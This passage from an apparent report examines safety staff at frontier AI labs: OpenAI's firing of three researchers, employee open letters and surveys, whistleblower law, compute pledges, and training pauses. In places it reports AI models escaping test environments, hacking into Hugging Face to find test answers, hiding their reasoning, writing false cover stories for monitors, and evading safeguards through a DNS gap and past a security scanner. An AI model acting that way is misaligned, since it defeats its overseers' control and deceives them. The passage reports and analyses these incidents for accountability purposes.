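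| Work with other companies | Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, and checked with his managers. | No public details | Undisclosed |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. | No public details | Wang accepts that she opened it. OpenAI's view of why is undisclosed. |
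| The rules | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing. | The three broke "clear policies". | Disputed |
| The motive | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. | The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". | Disputed |

Korbak and Balesni don't deny that they gave information to outsiders, but they write that they stayed within their jobs and the rules at the time. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the rules allowed, and both sides could be describing the same rules honestly. A ban on sharing confidential information may be clear in general but still leave an employee unsure what to share with an investigator whom the company has invited in. For example, if METR had asked Korbak whether a set of logs was complete, and a truthful answer would have revealed something about an unreleased model,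 he could not have known from a general confidentiality policy whether to answer. The written policy, with its date, and the messages would settle much of the dispute.

The reasons also differ, since Korbak's concerned METR and Wang's concerned an email account. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It would be a strange coincidence if three people on related projects had committed unrelated offences that came to light in the same week, unless one investigation uncovered them all.

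A search for the source of the Astra article could have led OpenAI to fire safety researchers without anyone intending to punish safety work. Investigators would start with people who knew about monitorability, and would find that they talked to outsiders constantly because their work required it. But a manager who wanted an excuse to fire them could also have used such a search, and nothing public rules that out. The researchers mention a rumour that they had shared a memo from the board, and say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it. If that is true, the investigation was not thorough on at least one point.

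Wang's account is the easiest to verify. OpenAI's systems should have a record of her request to remove the access, and the executive should have her message reporting the mistake. If both exist and OpenAI had no other complaint against her, firing her was extremely harsh. If they don't exist, she is much less credible.

OpenAI's refusal to give details shouldn't count for much against it. Employers rarely discuss individual dismissals, partly because a former employee can sue over what the employer says, and a full account of a leak may reveal the same information again. But OpenAI publicly accused three named people of a serious breach of trust. Future employers may hold the accusation against them, and the three cannot answer it properly without knowing what they are accused of doing.

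OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, but OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Two such cases in under three years suggest that OpenAI either hadn't made its rules on outside contact clear to safety staff or hadn't persuaded them to follow them. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort, and it would help OpenAI too if its account of the dismissals is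 true.

Both sides agree that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had publicly called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They write that Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. The researchers want OpenAI and its competitors to stop any development that would make models harder to monitor for as long as the companies rely on monitoring for safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost people who were working on a problem that its chief scientist considers serious.

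In their letter, the three mainly warn that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak up. They wrote it only about a week after they left and gave no examples, though former colleagues may well have told them so in confidence. Their fear that OpenAI will use the affair to restrict outside auditors is easier to test. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The damage may be small if METR's staff get that access and can still speak freely with OpenAI's researchers. But if every conversation has to go through a lawyer, evaluators may receive the documents they request without learning which others they need.

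Two weeks later, on 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* described the same positions. The company cited violations of its rules on information, and the researchers replied that the contact was part of their work.

### What each person could know

Complaints about resources are the most useful of these, because the person making them can know the facts and the company can check them. Leike's complaint is the only clear example. OpenAI has records of how much computing power each team received and could have published them if he was wrong.

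Few of these people described a safety decision that managers had overruled. Beiermeister and Hitzig opposed particular products on policy grounds. Neither they nor Leike, Sharma or Coxon claimed publicly that their company had released a product even though a test had found a dangerous fault. Such releases may be rare at the frontier labs. But a former employee who described an internal test result could face a lawsuit, whereas someone who writes that safety has taken second place to products reveals nothing confidential. The anonymous ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did report that companies had known about some faults before release. Public resignation letters may therefore be vague as much because of legal risk as because the writers had nothing specific to report.

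People who allege retaliation know what they did and what their managers told them, but usually not what the managers said to each other, which is what matters for judging motive. Balesni's explanation of the October dismissals is therefore an inference, as is any outsider's.

Forecasts make up most of the rest. Brundage thought that nobody was ready for AGI, and Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI was fairly close to it and not ready to handle the consequences. Coxon feared that pressure to race would lead labs to cut corners. Lab employees do have an advantage here, because they use models months before the public does. In 2026 they could see how often a model noticed that it was being tested, which Coxon called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This is useful to know, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. But a forecast of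 human extinction also depends on what goals future models will have, what safeguards will exist by then and how governments will react, and pretraining researchers have no special expertise in those questions.

Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many people joined Anthropic because they already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so it isn't surprising that several of them agreed with Coxon. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had arrived as sceptics and changed their minds because of something they saw at work.

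### Who speaks, and who leaves quietly

Thousands of people work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the public has heard from a few dozen of them. Contented employees seldom post about the safety work, and colleagues may suspect flattery if they do. An unhappy employee may stay because she has unvested shares or thinks she can do more good inside. Unusually, Hubinger criticised Anthropic's readiness, defended its intentions and kept his job. Anthropic evidently tolerates that much dissent from a senior researcher, though a junior one might be reluctant to voice it.

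The people who left also have interests of their own. Leike joined Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company, within two weeks of resigning. Sutskever's new company markets itself on the idea that other labs can't be trusted to put safety first, though he has never said this about OpenAI. Brundage later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and it will attract more donations if people think the companies need auditing. None of this shows that they were insincere, since people who sincerely care about safety also tend to look for jobs in it.

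Former employees more often have a financial reason to keep quiet. Anyone who still owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could lose a lot of money if a scandal damaged the stock-market flotations that both companies are preparing, and some staff have had to choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. People who speak against their own financial interest deserve more trust, at least about what they saw.

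Figures on staff turnover would avoid some of these biases, because they include people who leave silently. But there are no reliable figures for safety staff, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a retention rate for them. The best-known estimate is from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them were left. He had worked with many of them, but he had left four months earlier and was a critic of the company. The estimate also depends on who counts as working on AGI safety, and it leaves out anyone OpenAI had hired since.

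The venture-capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees for at least two years after hiring them, and OpenAI 67%. These figures cover all staff and come from public career profiles, which people update irregularly. OpenAI's researchers are also in such demand that many would leave even if they were happy with its safety work.

Kokotajlo's figure would be much more informative alongside the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months. If 14 of 30 safety researchers left while only one in ten of their colleagues did, something was wrong with the safety work or with how the company treated the people doing it. If a third of their colleagues left too, much of the loss may have come from rival job offers and the aftermath of the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI's hiring also matters, because a team that loses 14 people and recruits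 20 ends up larger, but the newcomers may need a year to learn which of the old warnings still matter.

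## Employee letters and surveys, and the limits on what staff may say

Open letters and surveys give some evidence of what current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier labs think. But contracts, company shares and gaps in the law affect who speaks and what they talk about.

### The letters of 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". SCMP's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their argument that, until governments oversee AI companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Broad confidentiality agreements kept the signers from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect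 people who report illegal activity, and many of the dangers the signers feared did not involve breaking the law. The signers wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and they did not ask anyone to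 slow down yet.

Employees of frontier AI companies could sign by name or anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names some senior signers, including Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired that autumn, also signed.

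The 2026 letter has about a hundred times as many signatures as the 2024 one, but criticism of the companies has not necessarily grown as much. The 2024 signers accused their employers of silencing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, so an Anthropic employee who signed it was agreeing with the company's chief executive.

A letter from February 2026 put more pressure on the signers' own employers. More than 200 people at Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon was also negotiating with their companies (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). The letter concerned what customers do with AI, so it isn't evidence about how well the companies test or control their models.

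### What share of staff signed, and what share agree

On the evening the July letter was released, Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided the number of signatures from each company by its LinkedIn headcount. He got 9.8% for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% for Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219).

These figures are rough, partly because LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the 199 signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud division. The headcounts also include recruiters and salespeople, who may know little about safety. Thezvi notes that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

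Even exact figures would not show how many employees agree with the letter. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 200 people agree with a letter, and half of them sign because the chief executive already has. At the second, 600 agree, but only one in twenty signs, because most are afraid for their jobs or never get round to it. The first company has 100 signatures and the second has 30, although three times as many people agree at the second.

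The signature rates in this example, 10% and 3%, are close to the real rates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The real rates are consistent with his description, but they would also be consistent with OpenAI's staff understanding the risks better than Anthropic's.

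An anonymous poll of randomly chosen staff would be much more informative. If a pollster picked 100 of the 1,000 employees at random, and all of them answered and 40 agreed, the share of all employees who agree would probably be between 30% and 50%. If only 20 answered, the pollster would again have to guess what the other 80 thought.

### Worry about AI and worry about the employer

The July letter does not mention any company's safeguards, so signing it isn't a judgement on them. An employee could think Anthropic's safeguards are as good as anyone could make them and still want governments to be able to slow every company down.

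On the first day, 70 signers left public comments, and their reasons for signing varied. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of progress was dangerous yet, though he had seen it push labs to cut corners on safety. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected AI to turn out well but took the risk of catastrophe seriously.

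A few of the comments are closer to the critics' view. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was forcing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. But both were describing the whole industry, and only about 6% of the signers commented.

The letter's supporters accept that it is vague. Thezvi thinks it is deliberately ambiguous so that people with different beliefs could sign it, and approves of this. Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models escaping from tests, while some signers meant the end of humanity.

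Some outsiders suspected the signers of advertising their products, or of wanting regulations that would keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. O'Callahan is a software engineer at Google, so he can vouch less well for the executives on the list than for the people he knows.

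Surveys of AI researchers can also measure fear of the technology rather than opinions of any company. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Respondents could give that answer without knowing anything about how a company such as OpenAI reviews its products before launch.

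### Doubts about unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, is more directly about the companies' own safeguards. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning, or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

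Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives underestimated the risks.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither reply contradicts what the employees said about the tests.

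Two dozen people can't establish what "many employees" believe at companies with about 16,000 staff in total. Mills could only use the accounts of people willing to discuss confidential work with a reporter, and such people often want something to change. The descriptions of the tests deserve more weight than the estimate of employee opinion, because the tests should have left records. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could check how often a model had written a false account of its reasoning.

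The companies had also not released these models. If staff raised doubts and managers held the models back, the safeguards against a dangerous launch worked. It would be more worrying if the companies were using the same models widely internally while their controls were failing. Evidence of whether a reviewer had tried to restrict internal use, and whether managers listened, would help to settle this.

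### Surveys of frontier-lab staff

One early attempt to collect staff opinion was a report by the company Gladstone AI, commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, and TIME reported in March 2024 that many safety workers at the labs were worried about the incentives driving their executives' decisions. But those interviewed included government officials and outside experts, and the lab employees were not a random sample.

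The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Berlin, has since tried to survey frontier-lab staff. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its contacts, and later invited any insider to respond. About half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. At companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% of respondents didn't know it existed.

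All of the respondents doubted that the government would understand a report from them or act on it. Unanimous answers are more likely in a survey of 20 people than in a larger one, and people who know a whistleblowing charity may distrust official channels more than their colleagues do. The survey is still useful evidence that some insiders wouldn't know where to take a concern.

AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI was still recruiting respondents in June 2026 and does not appear to have published the report it promised. Protecting respondents' anonymity makes it harder to verify that they work at these companies. AIWI lets them leave out their employer's name, and tries to detect impostors by asking about details that only an insider would know. It promises to collect no metadata,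 but also says it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey.

The new survey covers concerns employees might raise, barriers to raising them and how companies evaluate them. AIWI says it will not compare companies, so even a large response might not show what share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's employees think their company does enough.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on an October 2026 survey from Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. But the question combined concerns about safety, capability and accuracy, so the 82% would include people who kept quiet about a chatbot's exaggerated test score as well as people who kept quiet about a biological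 weapon. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs, so we can't apply the figure to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing who answered.

### Contracts, shares and secrecy

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth according to AIWI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that it has since removed the policy. Whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, to investigate.

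The policy makes OpenAI's earlier record hard to interpret. Someone who left in 2023 and said nothing about safety may have had no complaint, or may have signed the agreement to keep their vested equity.

Shares can discourage criticism even without such a clause. Anthropic has gone public since Coxon gave up his unvested shares. As employees become free to sell their shares, some may risk less money by speaking out. New recruits will still lose unvested shares if they leave early.

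Staff also can't report what they never see. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying he couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on. At such a company, a large majority of staff could honestly say they had seen nothing alarming.

Famous researchers have much more freedom. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes scientists whose pay packages reach hundreds of millions of dollars and who openly criticise their employers' strategies on X. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI said internal debate was good but its policies depended on what it was seeing in its technology.

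These researchers can speak out because the company can't easily replace them, but a junior tester on a temporary contract lacks that protection. Even for senior staff, the October dismissals at OpenAI may have made speaking out riskier. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. Koch, Turner and Scorah all support whistleblowers. OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with speaking out.

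### Reporting a concern inside the company

About three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first raised their concerns with their employer, as AIWI points out in *Call on AI Companies* (2025), its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One insider told AIWI that using the official channel would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Consequences like these, such as a duller project, would be hard to prove.

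OpenAI has the most detailed public policy. In January 2026 it replaced a three-page document with a 13-page one. The new policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which can go to senior leaders and possibly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the company had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

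AIWI also found important gaps in the policy, which doesn't explain how an employee can appeal or how independent the compliance team is from the executives it might have to investigate. OpenAI's promises not to retaliate may also be unenforceable where no law backs them. At the time, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable.

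AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research on federal cases of companies retaliating against whistleblowers, more than nine in ten of which involved someone who had reported internally. But if most people tell their employer first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if reporting internally is no riskier than reporting externally. Comparing the risks would require knowing what share of people who reported internally suffered retaliation, and what share of those who reported externally did.

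### What the law protects

American law has no general protection for an employee who warns that a legal activity is dangerous. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Private-sector employees are usually protected only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing. A Supreme Court ruling also excludes those who tell only their employer from the main protection for SEC whistleblowers.

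| Law | Position | What it adds | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Anonymous internal reporting, protection from retaliation and a right to report to the authorities | A high threshold for reports of danger, and uncertainty about which employees it covers |
| EU whistleblower rules | Extension to breaches of the EU's AI Act was due in August 2026 | Internal reporting channels and protection from retaliation | The report generally has to concern a breach of law |
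| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025; not law as of August 2026 | Protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger, even if no law forbids it | Little detail on how independent internal channels must be |

According to Sayidali and colleagues, SB 53 protects a warning about danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model that broke into Hugging Face was looking for the answers to a test, so the law might not have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the authorities in advance that the model could break into another company. The employee would have a better case under the proposed federal act, which would require only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

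SB 53 requires companies to tell whistleblowers each month how an investigation is going, and to report to their officers and directors each quarter. OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise either, though AIWI notes that the company may do both in practice. The law defines "covered employees" as those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, which might exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon. AIWI thinks OpenAI has interpreted the term generously, because the company's policy lets any employee use the anonymous channel.

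European law may protect reports of less dramatic failures. Koch said in the 2025 interview that monitoring at a frontier company, which he did not name, had been broken for about three to four weeks after a major release. In the EU, an employee might be able to report this as a breach of the AI Act, because a company that can't see how people use its model probably can't meet its duties to manage and report risk. An employee in San Francisco might have no such protection. However, AIWI believes that several AI companies' policies break the existing EU directive.

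The proposed US act would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Their version would extend the protection to contractors, who can also see serious problems. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider and took his concerns about the safety work to the board, and he says the company dropped him from the programme for doing so.

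The act may not pass. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November elections. California's existing protection may not be secure either. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from the same month would override state AI laws. Whether employees lost protection would depend on what the final federal law contained.

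Legal protection also can't remove every risk. Beri and Baker (2026) studied about 30 whistleblowers and found that four had received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Well-documented cases are probably more extreme than ordinary ones, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't know how extreme her own case will be.

### When disclosure is dangerous

Companies have some good reasons to limit what staff say. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because these could expose trade secrets. Some disclosures could do more than commercial harm. An employee who explains exactly how a model escaped its test environment might give attackers a method that still works. Someone who publishes a secret training technique might speed up the AI race she is worried about. After a leak,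 a company may also tell fewer employees about its riskiest projects, so fewer people could notice a problem.

This objection applies to some disclosures much more than others. An employee who reveals that the monitor can't read instructions hidden in pictures gives attackers information they can use the same day, while one who reveals that monitoring was off for three weeks last March tells them about a fault the company has already fixed. A company that forbids both disclosures on security grounds is protecting its reputation as well as the public.

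Secrecy can also leave a danger in place. Koch and his co-authors cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language website. OpenAI kept the incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Other website owners could have used those weeks to look for similar intrusions.

A confidential report to a qualified official avoids most of the security risk, but the official has to understand it, and AIWI's respondents doubted that anyone in government would. AIWI offers a partial alternative called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask an independent expert questions without naming their employer or revealing confidential information. An employee could ask how worrying it is when a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. She would have more trouble getting useful advice if the danger lay in a secret detail of the model's design,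 because she couldn't describe that detail.

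## What companies report about their own staff, spending, pauses and promises

Companies can publish much of what their employees may not reveal. In blog posts, policies and filings with regulators, they describe the people they employ to reduce harm and the expensive training runs they have stopped. They also decide what to leave out, and several have softened earlier promises.

### Staff and money

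Microsoft reported in 2023 that its responsible-AI staff consisted of 129 full-time specialists and more than 200 others. A year later, its first transparency report put the total at more than 400. Comparing that total with Microsoft's workforce of about 220,000 reveals little, because many of those employees had nothing to do with AI.

Meta's numbers are far larger. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate committee that about 40,000 people at Meta worked on safety and security, and that it had spent more than $20 billion on this since 2016. But much of that work is moderating what people post. The Responsible Innovation team that Meta closed had about two dozen members. Google promised to double its number of ethics researchers to 200, but later refused to give staff numbers. The team of about 90 that it moved out of DeepMind is one of several groups doing such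 work.

Some of the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic describe responses to emergencies. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability work after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. That is nearly 3% of the 5,567 people who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn in July. The move was large for the company, but it also suggests that too few people had been doing this work before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on "a failure of operational security".

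Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people who recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. If OpenAI replaced each of them with a new graduate, its headcount would not show the loss.

Anthropic, at least, can afford to hire. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reviews the prospectus that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly.

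### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team for safety research in July 2023, it promised the research "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team closed ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team had never received anything close to that amount.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI was buying more all the time. If OpenAI had 100 units that month and tripled its total every year, it would have 900 units by July 2025, and the promised 20 would be about 2% of its total.

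The pledge was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which found that the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. That would break the pledge on the first two readings. On the third, OpenAI could have been on schedule until it closed the team, which made it impossible to deliver the rest.

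The way OpenAI treated the Superalignment team's requests for computing power suggests that its pledge had little influence on its budget. The company allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused these requests from the team. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which left the team without the influence of its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever. Another said the problems had been there from the start. OpenAI could still have given the remaining computing power to the researchers it moved to other groups, since it had made the pledge to the research effort.

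The sources were anonymous, and some were afraid of losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. When Altman and Greg Brockman answered Jan Leike's public criticism, they described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. This may be OpenAI's best defence, since a company can reasonably decide that a research plan is wrong and spend the money elsewhere. But OpenAI had made the pledge publicly, and it could have announced the change of plan too.

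### What a share of the budget leaves out

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, that would not have shown outsiders that it was doing enough. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, and a team that small might not have been able to make good use of a fifth of the company's computers. Extra computing power also does little for a problem nobody knows how to solve. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a fivefold increase in safety research still left a 54% chance of catastrophe.

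The share of spending that a company reports as safety also depends on what it counts. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do harm and more useful, so a company could count all, half or none of that cost as safety. Two companies with identical budgets could then report 5% and 25%.

Safety spending can also rise because the danger has risen. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring and stronger isolation for models in training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these measures added an average of 20% to the computing power needed for parts of training. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. The money is probably well spent, but OpenAI was spending more because its earlier controls had failed. Someone who looked only at the budget might conclude that OpenAI had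 become safer than a company whose models had never escaped.

Knowing which safety tasks went undone would be more useful. If a company listed the tests its staff had asked to run before a launch and said which ones it had refused to pay for, outsiders could debate whether those tests mattered.

### When work stopped

Pauses provide better evidence than budgets do that safety concerns can override a company's plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several pauses, and the table shows what came before each one.

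| Company and date | What stopped or slowed | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned runs for longer | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that a model called Astra was dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training reached the public internet |
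| OpenAI, date not given | Staff use of a new model that works alone for long periods | Incidents in which the model got round safeguards, including a security scanner |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Non-essential training | Models gained unauthorised access to outside systems |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The start of training for a recent model | No incident disclosed; Anthropic wanted better security |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new advanced models | Amodei wanted safety measures to keep pace with development |

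Most of these pauses followed a failure. The clearest exception is the part of OpenAI's summer pause that concerned Astra. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI wrote this rule before it had any model that dangerous.

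In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical rating for hacking. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It had acted before it was sure, and had arguably done more than the rule required, since the rule allows development to continue if the safeguards are good enough.

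But OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason in its August announcement, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to it. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused for Astra alone. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts last.

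The September pause began with a model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models and said it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

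This pause set OpenAI back, because it abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. However, ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to software developers kept running, as 北京商报 points out. A pause in training delays future products without immediately reducing sales, so it's a weaker test of a company's priorities than withdrawing a profitable product.

A month before the incident, OpenAI had promised to follow a new procedure. Forlini writes that staff had to pause the training run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. In September the monitoring system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The alarm was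 real, so OpenAI seems to have missed its own deadline by about two hours, unless the run was exempt from the procedure.

Anthropic was slower to accept that it needed to pause. In mid-August it published a 186-page report and said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards the report described. By 12 September, Amodei was arguing that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

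The release pause could reduce Anthropic's sales, especially if a rival releases a better model. But it does not necessarily stop Anthropic from training stronger models or using them internally. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Mills a week earlier that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### New reviews and safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's November document on managing frontier risk is meant to make stopping less dependent on a crisis. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards.

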